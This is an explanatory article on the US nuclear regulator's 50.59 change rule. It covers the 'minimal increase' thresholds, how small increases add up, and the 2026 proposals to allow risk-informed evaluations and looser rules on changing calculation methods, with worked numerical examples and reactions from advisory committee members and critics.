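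In July 2016, the NRC approved the removal after all, along with new operating restrictions that Dominion had proposed. If one of the four lines is out of service and the two reactors together are sending out more than 1,650 megawatts, Dominion normally has 72 hours to restore the line, or longer if it takes specified precautions. The NRC had already concluded that suitable output limits would have protected both reactors in May 2014. If the engineers had written an evaluation in 2012, they might have thought of such limits before they were needed.

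## The eight criteria and the meaning of a minimal increase

If Dominion's engineers had written an evaluation in 2012, they would have had to compare the removal of the detection system with eight criteria. In plain words, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a license amendment for any change that would:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent
2. make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction
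3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the report
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover
7. take the plant past a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or alter the limit itself
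8. depart from a method of evaluation described in the report

Criteria 1 to 4 cover known events becoming more likely or more harmful, and only these have the "more than minimal" threshold. Criteria 5 and 6 cover new events, criterion 7 covers the barriers, and criterion 8 applies only to changes in how engineers do the safety calculations.

The rule does not define "minimal". The 1999 notice describes it as a qualitative standard, so engineers can rely on judgment instead of calculations. For those who do calculate, the Nuclear Energy Institute's February 2000 draft of NEI 96-07 gives numbers.

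### More frequent accidents

The engineers first list the accidents in the report that the change could affect. The original licensing sorted events into broad classes of probability, typically those that designers expected about once a year, those they expected about once in the plant's life, and serious accidents they did not expect but had to design against. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class needs approval. A change that leaves it in the same class may also need approval, because the classes are so wide that an accident could become several times more frequent without leaving its class.

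Within a class, engineers usually judge whether the change would cause a discernible increase. As under NSAC-125, they can disregard an increase that is too small or uncertain to detect. The plant must still meet the codes and standards that apply to it, however small the increase looks.

When engineers do calculate the frequency, the draft guide allows an increase of up to 10 percent. Suppose a pipe break has a calculated frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and a new pump would make the pipe vibrate more. The licensee can install the pump without approval if the frequency rises to 1.08 in 10,000, but not if it rises to 1.2 in 10,000.

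Under an alternative test for very rare accidents, an increase of any size passes if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million per year, or below a threshold specific to the plant. An accident that starts at one in 100 million per year could therefore become 90 times more frequent and still pass, which is reasonable enough because it would still be very rare.

### Less reliable equipment

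For equipment, the draft guide's limit is a factor of two. If a valve fails to close once in 1,000 attempts and its replacement would fail once in 600, the change passes. The Nuclear Energy Institute took both the factor of two and the 10 percent from a December 1998 NRC report. The allowance for equipment is presumably larger because a plant normally has a backup for any important part.

A change that stays within the factor of two may still need an amendment, because it also has to pass the test for accident frequency. For example, a plant might have two emergency diesel generators that each fail to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. Doubling the failure rate of one diesel doubles the chance that both fail, and therefore the frequency of a station blackout, which counts as an accident under the rule. The change would just pass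 the equipment test but raise accident frequency by far more than the 10 percent allowed, so the licensee would need an amendment.

In most evaluations, engineers examine the design and don't use failure rates. A licensee can usually replace a motor-driven valve with an air-driven one, or add a drain line that operators can isolate, if the new parts meet the applicable standards and the existing analysis covers any new way they could fail. Even replacing an automatic action with a manual one can pass, but the licensee has to add the action to its procedures and training, show that operators can finish it in time under realistic conditions, and consider whether they could recover from a mistake.

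Other changes need approval however small the calculated increase in risk, including any that would stress a part beyond what its design code allows or reduce the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence of safety systems. For example, if a new pipe connected two pumps that used to be fully separate, a leak in it could disable both.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), a letter from the expert panel that advises the NRC, agreed that the NRC should review any loss of redundancy. But the committee did not accept that every such loss raises the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally, and it worried that the NRC was forcing the answer to a question about probability to get the review it wanted. In separate comments, committee member Graham Wallis called the malfunction criterion "remarkably vague" and asked whether a minimal increase meant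 1 percent, 10 percent or perhaps 1,000 percent for a part with little effect on safety. The factor of two in the industry's draft, nine months later, settled this only for cases where someone calculates a failure rate.

### Higher radiation doses

"Consequences" in criteria 3 and 4 means the radiation dose that members of the public or control room operators would receive. It doesn't include the doses workers get during routine operation and maintenance, which other rules cover. The baseline for judging an increase is the licensee's own calculated dose, even if the NRC's reviewers calculated a different one when they licensed the plant.

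The regulations set legal limits on radiation dose, measured in rem. For someone at the edge of the area the licensee controls around the reactor, the limits in the 1999 guidance are 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, which absorbs radioactive iodine. The limit for control room operators is 5 rem. The NRC's Standard Review Plan, a manual for its reviewers, also gives lower guideline doses for accidents that are more likely than the worst ones. For a fuel-handling accident, the guideline is 75 rem to the thyroid.

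An increase is minimal if it passes both of these tests:

- It is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit.
- The new dose is no higher than the guideline in the Standard Review Plan, if there is one for that accident.

In one example from the 1999 notice, a plant has a calculated thyroid dose of 50 rem for a fuel handling accident. The gap to the legal limit is 300 − 50 = 250 rem, and a tenth of that is 25 rem. The licensee proposes a change that would raise the dose to 70 rem. The change does not need approval because the increase of 20 rem is less than 25 rem and the new dose is below the guideline of 75 rem.

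In another example, the dose starts at 25 rem and would rise to 65. The gap to the guideline is 275 rem, so the dose can rise by at most 27.5 rem, to 52.5, without prior approval. The licensee therefore needs an amendment, even though the plant would end up with a lower dose than in the previous example. The test mostly measures how much a single change raises the dose, and the guideline then caps the final dose.

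The allowance shrinks as a plant gets closer to the limit. If control room operators would receive 4 rem in an accident, a tenth of the remaining gap is 0.1 rem, so a ventilation change that raised the dose to 4.5 rem would need approval. Plants whose doses were above the guideline from the start get a fixed allowance of 0.1 rem. Their licensees could raise a dose from 77 to 77.1 rem without approval, but not to 77.2. The NRC regards differences of about 0.1 rem as within the error of the calculations.

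Engineers use the same arithmetic for the consequences of a malfunction. For instance, a licensee that wanted to keep more radioactive gas in a waste tank would recalculate the dose from a tank failure.

The choice of a tenth had no scientific basis. The NRC (1998) had also considered a flat allowance of 0.5 rem, and a sliding scale that let a plant far below a 300 rem limit add 30 rem at once but a plant near the limit add only 3 rem. Most commenters preferred a tenth of the remaining gap to the limit, although some wanted a fifth and others wanted to allow increases up to the limit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the figure "lacks sufficient justification", though the NRC's staff and the industry both supported it. The NRC adopted the tenth in its inspection guidance in 2001, and NEI (2011) kept it in a draft appendix for newer plants.

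### New kinds of accident and malfunction

Criteria 5 and 6 have no allowance for small increases, but they apply only to credible events. Almost any change could contribute to some unlikely accident if enough other things went wrong at once. An accident therefore counts as a new type only if it is about as likely as the accidents already in the report, under the same assumptions the designers used for those. The assumptions typically include the loss of outside power and the failure of one safety component. An accident that requires several independent failures does not count.

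A new cause of a known accident is not a new type of accident. If a modification creates another way for a large pipe to break, engineers consider it under the accident frequency criterion, because the plant's safety analysis report already covers the break. Adding a small pipe to a room where the report already assumes a larger pipe bursts doesn't create a new type of accident either, since the larger break is worse.

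The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of several steam generator tubes bursting at once. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that becomes steam for the turbine. Engineers have studied multiple ruptures extensively, but many plants were not designed for them because they were so unlikely. If a change made them about as likely as the accidents in the report, the licensee would need an amendment.

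Criterion 6 depends on the result of a malfunction, not its cause. A new pump might seize in a way the old one never could. If the report already assumes that the pump stops, the plant's response is the same and criterion 6 is not met, but the engineers still have to consider whether the pump is now more likely to stop. The distinction between result and cause also matters when software replaces older controls, since one error can make several devices fail together.

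By contrast, suppose the licensee adds a normally open vent line to the outlet of an emergency cooling pump. Gas could collect in the piping and keep the system from working properly. If the report considered only a pump that stops, this would be a different result and the change would need approval.

The 1999 rewrite dropped the words "may be" from these two criteria as well. A licensee now needs an amendment only if it can reasonably conclude that the change would create the possibility.

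### Limits on the barriers

Three barriers separate the fuel from the public at an operating plant: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, and the containment building. The safety analysis report gives numerical limits for each barrier, such as the highest pressure the containment is designed to withstand. Engineers set these limits some distance below the point where they expect the barrier to fail.

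Criterion 7 applies if a change would take the plant past one of these limits by any amount. Below the limit, a licensee can use up all the remaining room in a single change, as long as the change meets none of the other criteria. In an example from the 1999 notice, the backup pumps that supply water to the steam generators should deliver 700 gallons a minute according to the report, but tests show that they can now deliver only 500. The licensee reruns its safety analyses and finds that 500 gallons is enough to keep every barrier within its limits. Because pump flow is not a barrier limit, the licensee can leave the pumps alone and revise the report without asking the NRC, even though the flow has fallen by more than a quarter.

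The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought this criterion left a gap. The real margin is the distance between the limit and the point of failure, and a change can move the point of failure without changing the limit. The committee's example was a hardened vent, a strong pipe that lets operators release pressure from the containment. Installing one leaves the design pressure unchanged but adds a way to open the containment below its failure pressure. The committee proposed covering any likely reduction in the real margin, but the NRC kept the simpler wording. A vent might still meet one of the other criteria, so the gap is probably narrower than the example suggests.

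### What happens when small increases add up

The biggest weakness of the "minimal increase" standard is that it applies to one change at a time. Under paragraph (c)(3) of the rule, the baseline moves after each change, and the draft guide's test for accident frequency likewise compares each change with the frequency just before it. A licensee could therefore make a long series of changes, each within its allowance, without ever measuring the total increase from the plant the NRC originally licensed.

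The table shows the effect of using the full allowance every time. The dose column starts at 50 rem to the thyroid, with a legal limit of 300 rem and no lower guideline.

| Number of changes | Accident frequency compared with the start | Dose (rem) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 152.4 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 212.8 |
| 25 | 10.83 | 282.1 |

Accident frequency compounds. It more than doubles after eight changes, and after 25 an accident that started at 1 in 10,000 per year is at about 1 in 920. For dose, each step is a tenth of the remaining margin to 300 rem, so the dose never reaches 300 rem, but ten changes use up about two thirds of the original margin and 22 use up 90 percent. The factor of two for equipment is the most permissive of the three on paper, since five doublings would make a part 32 times as likely to fail.

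A real plant is unlikely to follow this path exactly. Licensees write about five evaluations a year for each reactor, spread over many accidents and pieces of equipment, and most changes would use only part of the allowance. Some changes also improve safety. Twenty-five maximum increases in the frequency of one accident are hard to imagine, but eight over several decades are more plausible.

The Standard Review Plan caps radiation doses because its guidelines don't change when the baseline does. In the fuel handling example, a single full step takes the dose from 50 rem to the guideline of 75. After that, the licensee can add only 0.1 rem at a time. For accidents without a lower guideline, only the legal limit caps the dose, which could climb as the table shows.

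Increases under the 0.1 rem allowance can add up. Read literally, the NRC's inspection guidance exempts increases of about that size even if they fail the usual tests, and it doesn't limit how many a licensee can make. Ten of them would raise a control room dose from 4 rem to the legal limit of 5, while ten increases that each used a tenth of the remaining margin to that limit would raise it only to about 4.65.

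The caps on frequency are much looser. An accident cannot move into a more frequent class without approval, but if the next class begins at once in 40 years, the accident that starts at 1 in 10,000 per year would reach it only after 58 successive increases of 10 percent. The requirements to keep backups separate and to meet design codes probably protect the plant more, because they rule out the kinds of changes most likely to cause large increases.

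To deal with this problem, the NRC proposed in 1998 that licensees describe, in each update to the safety analysis report, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that its staff could track the cumulative effect. Many commenters objected that this would be burdensome and would force them to quantify increases they had assessed only by judgment. The NRC dropped the proposal in 1999 because it considered the criteria and the existing update requirements sufficient.

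The committee asked the NRC to explain how it would keep frequent use of the 10 percent allowance from eroding margins, but its members disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought the dose guidelines were protection enough, and some thought the worry about 10 percent was exaggerated. Wallis, the most critical, pointed out that repeated cuts of any percentage eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing. He suggested that the NRC state openly that the rule allowed plants to approach their limits "at a manageable rate". He added that designers had left the margins because their predictions were uncertain, and that he knew of no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk.

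Wallis was right about frequency, and the guidance does not resolve his concern. It does resolve it for doses where a guideline exists, and partly where only the legal limit applies. But an engineer who judges an increase in frequency to be minimal may not calculate a number, and without numbers nobody can later add up ten such decisions. The commenters' complaint about the reporting proposal was fair, and it also shows why the total is unknown. According to the American Nuclear Society, the July 2026 proposal would let licensees use calculated risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal.

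### Why a safer plant can still need approval

Suppose a licensee wants to add an automatic valve that would halve the radiation dose from a broken steam pipe. The valve might occasionally close by mistake, and the engineers calculate that this would make another accident in the report 15 percent more frequent. The plant may well be safer overall with the valve, but the licensee still needs an amendment, because the increase exceeds the 10 percent allowance and the rewritten rule still applies each criterion separately.

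A licensee also cannot use the benefit of one change to offset the harm from another, unless the two are linked. The draft industry guide would count changes as linked if the licensee makes them together to solve a single design or operational problem, but the NRC's narrower inspection guidance requires a functional link. The difference could matter in a case like Millstone's, where separating the power lines and removing the detection system were both meant to make the grid more reliable, but the new towers would have worked just as well with the detection system still in place.

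Because the baseline moves, a licensee can also need approval for a change that leaves the calculated dose below its original value. Suppose new filters cut the dose from a fuel handling accident from 70 rem to 30. Years later, the licensee wants to install simpler filters that would raise the dose to 60. The allowed increase is a tenth of the 270 rem between the current dose and the regulatory limit, so the dose can rise only to 57 without approval. The change therefore needs approval, even though the dose would still be below the original 70. Some commenters on the 1998 proposal raised a similar complaint.

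Changing a barrier limit needs approval even if the new limit is stricter. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, a licensee finds corrosion in a containment designed for 55 pounds per square inch and proposes lowering the design pressure to 48. The licensee would have to keep the calculated accident pressure below the new limit, but the NRC would still want to know that the building has become weaker.

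In all these cases, somebody has to decide whether a benefit outweighs a harm, and the rule reserves that decision for the NRC. This is sensible when the licensee has a financial interest in the answer, but according to the institute, some licensees under the old rule withdrew beneficial changes once they learned that they would need an amendment. Allowing minimal increases should make that less common, but it would not help the licensee with the automatic valve, which would have to wait for an amendment or do without the valve.

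## Using calculated risk to justify a change

The licensee with the automatic valve needs an amendment because the valve would make one accident 15 percent more frequent. The current guidance requires this even if that accident would rarely damage the reactor. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees calculate how often such an accident would damage the reactor, and treat the increase in frequency as minimal if it adds little enough to the plant's overall risk.

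### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

For a safety analysis report, engineers assume that each accident on a list happens and show that the plant would withstand it. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they instead list the events that could upset the plant, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each one occurs. Then they work out which equipment and operator actions would have to fail before the core overheated, and multiply the probabilities along each path from the initial event to overheating.

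Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years. It has two independent emergency diesel generators, and both fail to start together once in 10,000 attempts. When both fail, the operators still save the core nine times in ten. The yearly chance of core damage along this path is 0.02 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁷, or one in five million.

A real model has thousands of paths. It also includes faults that disable both diesels at once, such as contaminated fuel, and these often add more risk than two separate failures. The sum over all the paths is the core damage frequency, the calculated yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core.

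Large early release frequency is the yearly chance of an accident that also lets a large amount of radioactive material escape before people nearby have time to leave. It is lower than the core damage frequency because the containment would hold in most accidents. Both figures are proxies for harm to the public, which is harder to calculate. The NRC derived them from its 1986 safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than a tenth of a percent to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer that its neighbors already face.

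### Why the 1999 rule left these figures out

Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on July 8, 2026, that many plants already had risk models in 1999, but the NRC considered the methods too immature for a licensee to rely on without review (transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, NRC, 2026). The commissioners accepted in 1999 that the agency might one day have what it needed to allow risk calculations.

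Much of that now exists. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a 2018 guide to using risk figures in amendment requests, refers to a 2009 industry standard for models of a reactor at power. Outside engineers also review the models of operating plants.

The industry wasn't pressing for a numerical approach at the time either. According to a 1999 NRC staff paper, many commenters expected to judge probability qualitatively and wanted the agency to make clearer that it did not expect calculations.

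The two kinds of analysis also treated rare accidents differently. The NRC licensed plants on the basis that they could survive certain accidents, however unlikely. Much of a plant's emergency equipment exists because a very large pipe could suddenly break, but such a break is so rare that it may add almost nothing to core damage frequency. A licensee that relied only on the risk figures could conclude that some of this equipment hardly matters.

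### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". He directed the agency to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to set thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks".

The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of the agency's response. Its 17 provisions cover subjects from construction to license renewal, and the NRC estimates that together they would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. One provision would amend the change rule by loosening the criterion on methods of evaluation and adding a paragraph, 50.59(e), on calculated risk.

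Under the new paragraph, a licensee could use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident (criterion 1) or the likelihood of a malfunction (criterion 2). The other six criteria would apply as before. Using the assessment would be optional, so licensees could keep using engineering judgment.

The NRC's staff put the proposed limits in a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187:

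| Measure | Increase from one change must be below | Total after the change must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 5×10⁻⁷ a year (1 in 2 million) | 10⁻⁴ a year (1 in 10,000) |
| Large early release frequency | 5×10⁻⁸ a year (1 in 20 million) | 10⁻⁵ a year (1 in 100,000) |

These limits are for the current type of reactor, and the staff will consider other measures for designs that aren't cooled by ordinary water.

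A change that met all four limits would still have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. Defense in depth means several independent layers of protection, so the public stays safe even if one layer fails or engineers have misjudged it.

The model must also fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC must have accepted it in an earlier application. Charles Moulton of the NRC's staff told the safeguards committee that the requirement for earlier acceptance applies to each hazard separately. If a change affects the plant's response to earthquakes, for example, the licensee has to point to an approved application that used its earthquake model, or else use the existing route. A licensee also can't use the model's results while reviewers' findings relevant to the change are still open.

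Under these conditions, the company could not have used a standard risk model to justify the early fuel offloads at Millstone. Such a model calculates core damage frequency for a reactor at power, which does not include the heat in a spent fuel pool. It would have shown no added risk from starting the offloads too soon, because it would not have covered the change.

### Changes that would pass

Suppose the licensee with the two diesels wants a new starting system that would make one of them fail twice as often. Under the current guidance, the licensee would need an amendment because a station blackout would become twice as frequent.

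The chance of core damage along this path would rise from 2×10⁻⁷ to 4×10⁻⁷. The increase of 2×10⁻⁷ is less than half the proposed limit. If one in twenty of these accidents led to a large early release, the frequency of such releases would rise by 10⁻⁸, which is also well below its proposed limit. The licensee could go ahead if it showed that the plant kept its defense in depth and safety margins and that the change met none of the other criteria for requiring prior approval.

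The automatic valve would probably pass too. If the accident it makes more frequent contributes 10⁻⁶ to the plant's core damage frequency, a 15 percent increase adds only 1.5×10⁻⁷. Core damage frequency is also a total, so if the valve made other accidents less likely to damage the core, that benefit would offset the increase, which the current rule doesn't allow.

Even the 1,000 percent increase that Graham Wallis asked about in 1999 could count as minimal under the proposal, if the part mattered so little that core damage frequency hardly changed.

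### How much risk could build up

A reactor with a core damage frequency of 2×10⁻⁵ per year, or one in 50,000, is 8×10⁻⁵ below the cap of 10⁻⁴. If each change added just under the limit of 5×10⁻⁷, the licensee could make about 160 changes before reaching the cap. If the large early release frequency started at 2×10⁻⁶, it would reach its own cap after the same number of changes.

By then core damage would be five times as likely as at the start. If all 95 operating US reactors went from the first figure to the second, the expected national rate of core damage would rise from roughly once in 500 years to once in 100.

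No reactor is likely to get that far. At about five evaluations a year, 160 changes would take about 32 years, even if every evaluation used this route and the full allowance. Many changes would add almost nothing to the risk, and some would reduce it.

The proposal is stricter than the current guidance in how it treats repeated increases in risk. The current guidance allows successive increases of 10 percent, which compound, and does not require anyone to calculate the total. Under the proposal, the increases add rather than compound, the cap stays fixed when the baseline changes, and the licensee must know the plant's total risk each time. This partly answers Wallis's complaint that repeated small cuts eventually use up any margin, although a cap of five times the starting risk is loose.

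But the limits apply only when a licensee chooses to use them. Suppose failures of one pump account for 10⁻⁵ of a plant's core damage frequency, and a replacement would fail 20 percent more often. That adds 2×10⁻⁶, four times the proposed limit. The licensee could instead rely on the existing guidance, which allows a part to become up to twice as likely to fail. As long as the change met none of the other criteria, it would not need approval. Because the proposal leaves the existing guidance in place, a plant could even exceed the cap through changes that its engineers justified under that guidance.

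The NRC could close this gap by requiring any licensee with an approved model to calculate the risk of every change it evaluates. That would cost more, and the results could then count against a change as well as for it.

### The NRC's case

The Atomic Energy Act requires an amendment for significant changes to a plant, and the NRC argues that the commissioners have wide discretion to decide which changes are significant. It maintains that a very small increase in calculated risk does not undermine the basis on which it licensed the plant. When reviewing amendment requests, NRC staff already treat an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ a year as very small, and the proposed limit is half that.

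The agency also points to its long experience with these models. It already uses risk figures in its maintenance and fire protection rules and in its oversight of operating reactors. Engineers can use a model of the whole plant to find weaknesses they might miss when they study one assumed accident at a time. The NRC expects risk figures to make decisions under the change rule more consistent, and it stresses that they would supplement the existing safety analysis without replacing it.

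The argument about consistency is a good one. Two engineers who judge the same change by experience may well disagree about whether an increase is "discernible", and their judgment gives an inspector little to check. A calculation records assumptions and numbers that someone else can check.

The savings from this provision are probably modest, though. The staff estimates that the eight criteria lead to only about one amendment per site every ten years, and the new route could avoid only the amendments that depend on the first two criteria. Licensees might gain more from projects they would otherwise have dropped. If so, the number of amendments avoided would understate how often they used the route.

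### Judgments that licensees would make alone

In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter dated July 24, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the package overall and agreed that risk assessment has matured. Its main reservation about 50.59(e) concerned the conditions without numerical limits. The draft guide covers model quality and the frequency limits in detail, but its only instruction on safety margins is to provide "documentation and justification of how safety margins are maintained", and it has a matching line for defense in depth.

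In the diesel example, one engineer could argue that defense in depth is intact because the plant still has two separate diesels. Another could reply that a backup that fails twice as often is a weaker layer. More calculation won't settle the disagreement, because defense in depth is meant to protect the public if the calculation is wrong.

Today, when a licensee uses risk figures to support an amendment request, NRC staff check this judgment before the change goes ahead. Under the new paragraph, the licensee would make the judgment alone. The NRC refers licensees to its 2018 guide for a long discussion of both conditions, but it wrote that guide for requests that its staff would review.

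The committee recommended that the staff focus on these judgments in its first audits or inspections of changes made under the new paragraph, and adjust the guidance if necessary. This would help, but only after the first changes were in place. Examples of acceptable and unacceptable reductions in defense in depth would be more useful if licensees had them from the start.

The committee also mentioned the quality of the models, their uncertainty and the effect of updating them after the NRC has accepted them. Suppose better failure data lower a plant's calculated core damage frequency from 3×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁵. The plant itself has not changed, but the licensee now has room for 20 more changes, each at the limit. The committee thought decades of repeated peer reviews showed that such problems are manageable. That is reasonable for the operating plants, because the experience comes from them.

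At the July 8 meeting, committee member Scott Palmtag raised a different concern, that many changes would get "pushed under the rug" if core damage frequency were the only measure. Engineers put a lot of work into verifying quantities such as how close the fuel comes to overheating, but a change in one of these rarely affects core damage frequency. Palmtag was talking about the proposal's provisions on calculation methods, and the staff replied that those do not depend on core damage frequency. His objection applies better to the risk route, which does. But a change that takes the fuel's cladding past its design limit would still need approval under criterion 7, which weakens his objection.

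### Objections from outside the agency

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, told the committee on July 8 that he had not had enough time to study the package. From what he had heard, he thought the NRC was using risk assessment beyond the state of the art and abandoning uniform standards the public could understand, which he called a move "in the direction of chaos". He objected to the whole package and did not single out the change rule.

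His point about uniform standards is only partly convincing for 50.59(e). "More than a minimal increase" was never a clear standard, and a limit of 5×10⁻⁷ is more definite. But two plants could make the same change and get different answers because their models differ, and the conditions on margins and defense in depth still require a lot of judgment.

In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), filed on August 31, eleven states including Illinois and California asked the NRC to withdraw the package. The comments do not mention the change rule either, but some of their arguments are relevant to it. The attorneys general objected to letting companies decide which parts of a plant count as construction and which need strict quality assurance. They argued that the NRC should not delegate regulatory decisions to the companies it regulates, especially for new designs with little operating history.

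Applied as a general principle, this argument would rule out the change rule itself, which has left such decisions to licensees since 1962. It is more persuasive when applied to how far the practice should be extended. Under 50.59(e), licensees would make a judgment about defense in depth without the NRC staff review it now receives, and the attorneys general want that kind of judgment independently verified.

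They also complained about the pace. The NRC gave the public about 45 days to comment on the package, which overlapped with three other major proposals, and refused every request for more time. In 2024, it allowed 60 days for comments on a single new licensing framework, then extended the period to 120. The committee supported the package but warned that such broad and fast changes could contain contradictions, and it urged the staff to look for them before finishing the rule.

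The industry welcomed the proposal. Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute praised it at the July 8 meeting and asked only about the thresholds in another provision. The risk route is easy for the industry to accept because licensees could choose whether to calculate the risk.

### Where the proposal stands

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on July 16, 2026, and took comments until August 31. *Executive Order 14300* (2026), the agency's slides for a public meeting, gives December as the estimated publication date for the final rule, which would take effect 30 days later.

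The July proposal was still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor programs, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the executive order. There was no sign of a final version of the proposal by December 5, 2026, so licensees still had to judge increases under the 1999 criteria.

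The safeguards committee may be less involved in what follows. In November the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. It is unclear whether the first audits of 50.59(e) would count as novel or significant enough for the committee to examine.

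## Changes to calculation methods and to software

Most of the criteria in the change rule depend on a calculated value, such as a radiation dose, a pressure or, under the July 2026 proposal, a core damage frequency. If a licensee could switch to a new calculation method whenever the old one gave an unfavorable result, it could make almost any change without approval. Criterion 8 prevents this, but another part of the July proposal would loosen that criterion.

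The rule suits software poorly for a different reason. Copies of the same program contain the same errors, so one error in a digital upgrade can disable several backups at once, and engineers have no agreed way to calculate how likely that is.

### How a new calculation can hide a change

Suppose a licensee's report gives a thyroid dose of 50 rem for a fuel handling accident, and a planned change would raise it to 90. The licensee may add only 25 rem without approval and may not exceed the guideline of 75, so it needs an amendment. Then its engineers find a newer computer model in which the pool water traps more of the radioactive iodine. For the changed plant, this model gives 63 rem, only 13 more than the 50 in the report, so the change now seems not to need an amendment.

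The comparison is misleading, because the newer model would have given a lower dose for the unchanged plant too.

| Model used | Dose before (rem) | Dose after (rem) | Increase | Allowed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model for both | 50 | 90 | 40 | 25 |
| New model for both | 35 | 63 | 28 | 26.5 |
| Old model before, new model after | 50 | 63 | 13 | 25 |

The change fails if the engineers use either model consistently. It passes only if they mix the two.

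In 1997, the NRC's staff expected better computers to bring more accurate methods, but they did not accept comparisons between results from two different methods. According to the NRC's July proposal, the staff wanted engineers to choose a valid method, such as one the agency had already approved, and run it for the plant before and after the change.

That principle would not be enough by itself, because the licensee could first adopt the new model as a separate project and enter 35 rem in its report without changing the plant. It would then have 15 rem of extra room on paper. Criterion 8 prevents this by treating the new model itself as a change.

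The criterion also protects a margin that doesn't appear as a number in the report. The NRC's case for allowing minimal increases rests partly on the pessimistic assumptions in safety analyses. A licensee that replaces them with realistic assumptions weakens that case, even if the new assumptions are correct. The commissioners therefore wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" when a new method makes the results look better.

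### Altering a method and switching methods

Criterion 8 requires an amendment for a "departure" from a method of evaluation in the safety analysis report. The definition of "departure," which the NRC explained in a December 2016 draft of Regulatory Guide 1.187, has separate tests for altering part of a method and for switching to another method.

A licensee may alter an element of a method, such as one formula or assumption, if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A conservative result is one that makes the plant look worse. Suppose the report gives a peak accident pressure of 45 pounds per square inch for a containment designed for 55. If a revised formula gives 48 for the same accident, the revision is conservative. If it gives 41, the licensee needs an amendment, however good the new formula is. A result of 44.9 would probably count as essentially the same, since a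 difference that small is within the normal error of such calculations.

Under 50.59, a licensee can switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application, regardless of the results it gives. The licensee can switch to an approved method that gives a much lower pressure, but not to an unapproved one, even if it gives a higher pressure. The approval must cover the intended application because a model that the NRC approved for one reactor design may be wrong for another.

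The industry's guide, NEI 96-07, did not clearly separate the two tests. One of its examples allowed a revised method if the results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those of either the previous revision or another method that the NRC had accepted. An engineer could read this as permission to switch to an unapproved method just because its results resembled those of an approved one. The NRC's staff noticed the problem while reviewing licensees' screenings and evaluations.

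The phrase "previous revision" also caused trouble. If a plant's report uses the fourth revision of a computer program, and each later revision gives results 2 percent lower than the one before, each looks essentially the same as its predecessor, but after ten revisions the results are 18 percent lower. The NRC's staff insisted that engineers compare new results with those of the method currently in the report, so this licensee would have to compare the fourteenth revision with the fourth.

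This closes only part of the gap. If the licensee adopted each revision in turn and updated its report each time, it could apparently make the same total change in ten steps, just as it can with small increases in accident frequency.

The NRC's clarification took effect in May 2019, seven years after the tube leak at San Onofre in California, where one dispute was about a change of method. The NRC's current guide, issued in 2021, keeps the two tests separate, so a licensee that documents a revision as a switch to another method cannot rely on the "essentially the same" test.

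### Approving the checks instead of each model

Criterion 8 can keep old calculation methods in use after better ones exist. Many plants' reports still contain methods from the original licensing. A modern simulation may predict an accident more accurately, but if it gives a less severe result and the NRC hasn't approved it for that use, the licensee has to apply for an amendment. The NRC argues that this discourages licensees from adopting better tools and takes up reviewers' time with requests that improve the analysis.

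According to the NRC's transcript of the July 8 meeting, Mike Franovich said this restriction was written because simulation methods were not yet mature in 1999. He explained the restriction on risk figures the same way.

Under the proposed regulation, 10 CFR 50.221, a licensee could set up a program for checking its models and ask the NRC to approve the program. The checks have three parts:

- Verification means confirming that the computer program solves its equations correctly.
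- Validation means comparing its predictions with experiments or plant data.
- Uncertainty quantification means working out how far off the predictions could be.

The licensee would decide which models the program covers. It could use a model under the program only after the model passed the checks, which would have to be more thorough where an error would carry more risk. If a new method met the standards in the approved program, the licensee could put it into the safety analysis report without a license amendment.

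The NRC would have to approve a separate program tailored to each method of evaluation, because evidence for a model of how water boils around hot fuel does little to validate a model of how a building shakes in an earthquake. A licensee would therefore still need NRC approval once per method, but not for every later revision.

The NRC cites as a precedent the US Food and Drug Administration's November 2023 guidance on judging whether a computer model is credible. It also cites a standard for such checks that the aviation industry is writing with support from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

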